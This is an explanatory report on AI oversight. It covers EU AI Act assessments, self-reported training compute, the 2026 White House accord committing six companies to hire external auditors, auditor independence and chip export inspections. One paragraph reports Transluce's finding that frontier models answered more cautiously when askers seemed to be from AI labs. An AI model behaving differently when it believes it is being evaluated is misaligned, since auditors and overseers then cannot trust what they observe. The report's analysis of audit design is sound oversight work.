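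The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to their use and does not address whether chips have moved. Its strictest duties for systems already on the market apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must assess whether it conforms to the Act, and must do so again after any "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

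Under this definition, a provider can describe future updates in its original assessment and then make them without a new assessment. This is practical for software that changes every week, but it relies heavily on the provider describing the updates precisely. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it is also the first to judge whether a later change is substantial.

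The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's life, and to report serious incidents to the authorities. These duties were postponed in 2026 and will now start in December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and in August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Suppose a company runs its recruitment software on the invented operator's servers. If the operator swaps forty servers for identical ones from site B, the software works as before and the AI Act requires no new assessment, although an export inspector would want to know. If the recruitment company edits the software's instructions so that it rejects far more older applicants, the export inspector has no reason to care, but the change could well be a substantial modification under the Act. If an armed drone's software stops waiting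 for human approval and its chips are not subject to export controls, neither set of rules would apply, because the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, and extra duties on those whose models were trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that this threshold depends on figures that developers report themselves. The same was true of the American reporting rules that President Trump revoked in January 2025. None of the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical way to check such figures or to establish that a developer has disclosed every large training run. A developer could therefore pass an honest inspection of its chips and still misreport what it used them for.

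### The auditors that six companies agreed to hire

Voluntary outside auditing of AI companies is about to expand quickly in the United States. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that companies should have: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee everyone involved.

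The controls concern what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment. They cover risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and they should prevent models from breaking into computer systems. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company will hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards for the controls should be in place, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. An auditor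 hired at the December deadline may therefore have to wait a month for the standards to audit against.

The published commitments don't specify how often the auditors must work or when they must finish, and they leave some doubt about the task. As Mascellino describes the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls are working, which an accounting firm could do once a year. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to an auditor hired "to monitor model safety", which sounds more continuous. A company could plausibly meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a single review in the autumn of 2027.

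Neither the described controls nor the December commitments mention chips, data-centre inventories or hardware inspections. An auditor might look at hardware indirectly, for instance to check whether a test environment is cut off from the internet, but neither requires the auditor to count accelerators or locate them. This omission is most striking for Nvidia, which signed as a company that trains and deploys models. Its auditor could approve every control on those models without examining whether the chips Nvidia sells stay with their buyers.

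Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the people asking seemed to be from AI labs. A finding that a model refused dangerous requests should therefore include who the auditor appeared to be, just as a hardware finding should include whether the operator knew that inspectors were coming.

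### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest that private auditors of chip exports would face. People with a stake in the result can influence the choice, as a Super Micro manager allegedly did by arranging a "friendly" auditor for the first inspection.

Brundage and colleagues want contracts under which payment never depends on the audit's result, but they don't think that is enough, because an auditor may still expect future work or continued access to depend on favourable findings. They therefore want progress by the end of 2026 in moving away from direct payment by the audited company. At AAL-3, they would require the money to come from another source. They also propose public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body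 to audit the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB.

Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few clients. A firm that earned all its income in equal shares from the accord's six signatories would get about 17 per cent from each. There are more chip importers, so a firm that inspects data centres could stay below the limit more easily.

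A field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. Esther Duflo and fellow economists randomly assigned some auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit than auditors hired by factories in the usual way, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Auditing factory pollution also differs from auditing a data centre, but the experiment is still better evidence than most arguments about auditor independence have behind them.

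Some critics think auditors can lose their independence even without a financial conflict of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to do. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends.

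But Chiodo also says that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents alone would be no more use to them than none. Auditors with that access are likely to make friends at the company. Rotating them regularly would help, but it would also replace them just as they come to understand the company. The problem is smaller for hardware, because an inspector needs little help from company staff to tell whether an accelerator returned a valid signature. Even so, an inspector who is friendly with the staff might accept a substitute for a server they say is away for repair.

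Chiodo and Edwards also object to Anthropic's right to redact sensitive material from evaluators' reports. Amodei said the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one." A hardware regulator could limit the problem by listing what no operator may redact: the date, the number of sites and units, how the inspectors chose them, every failed or missing unit, and what the inspectors accepted without checking. The operator could still keep street addresses and floor plans out of the public version.

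The main argument for using accredited third parties in export control is that BIS has too few inspectors. An exporter's own compliance team could do some of the work, but it has to question sales that its employer wants to make. BIS could withdraw accreditation from private auditors who do poor work. Avellar and Grunewald would have these auditors inspect sites, trace documents, and check whether exporters had properly investigated their customers.

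One objection is that accreditation proves competence more easily than honesty. BIS would also need staff to run the scheme. According to Krywko, AI auditing lacks both an agreed standard and enough qualified people. This is a serious problem for model audits, since Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. It matters much less for hardware inspections, because a trained technician can open a server, run a standard test and record the result.

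Accreditation alone would let importers seek out the most lenient accredited firm. BIS could instead assign the auditors, have importers pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and repeat a random sample of inspections soon after the auditors leave. If BIS repeated 5 per cent of inspections and reliably recognised false reports, an auditor who falsified ten would have about a 40 per cent chance of being caught. That may be enough to deter a firm that would lose its accreditation and all its inspection work if caught filing a single false report.
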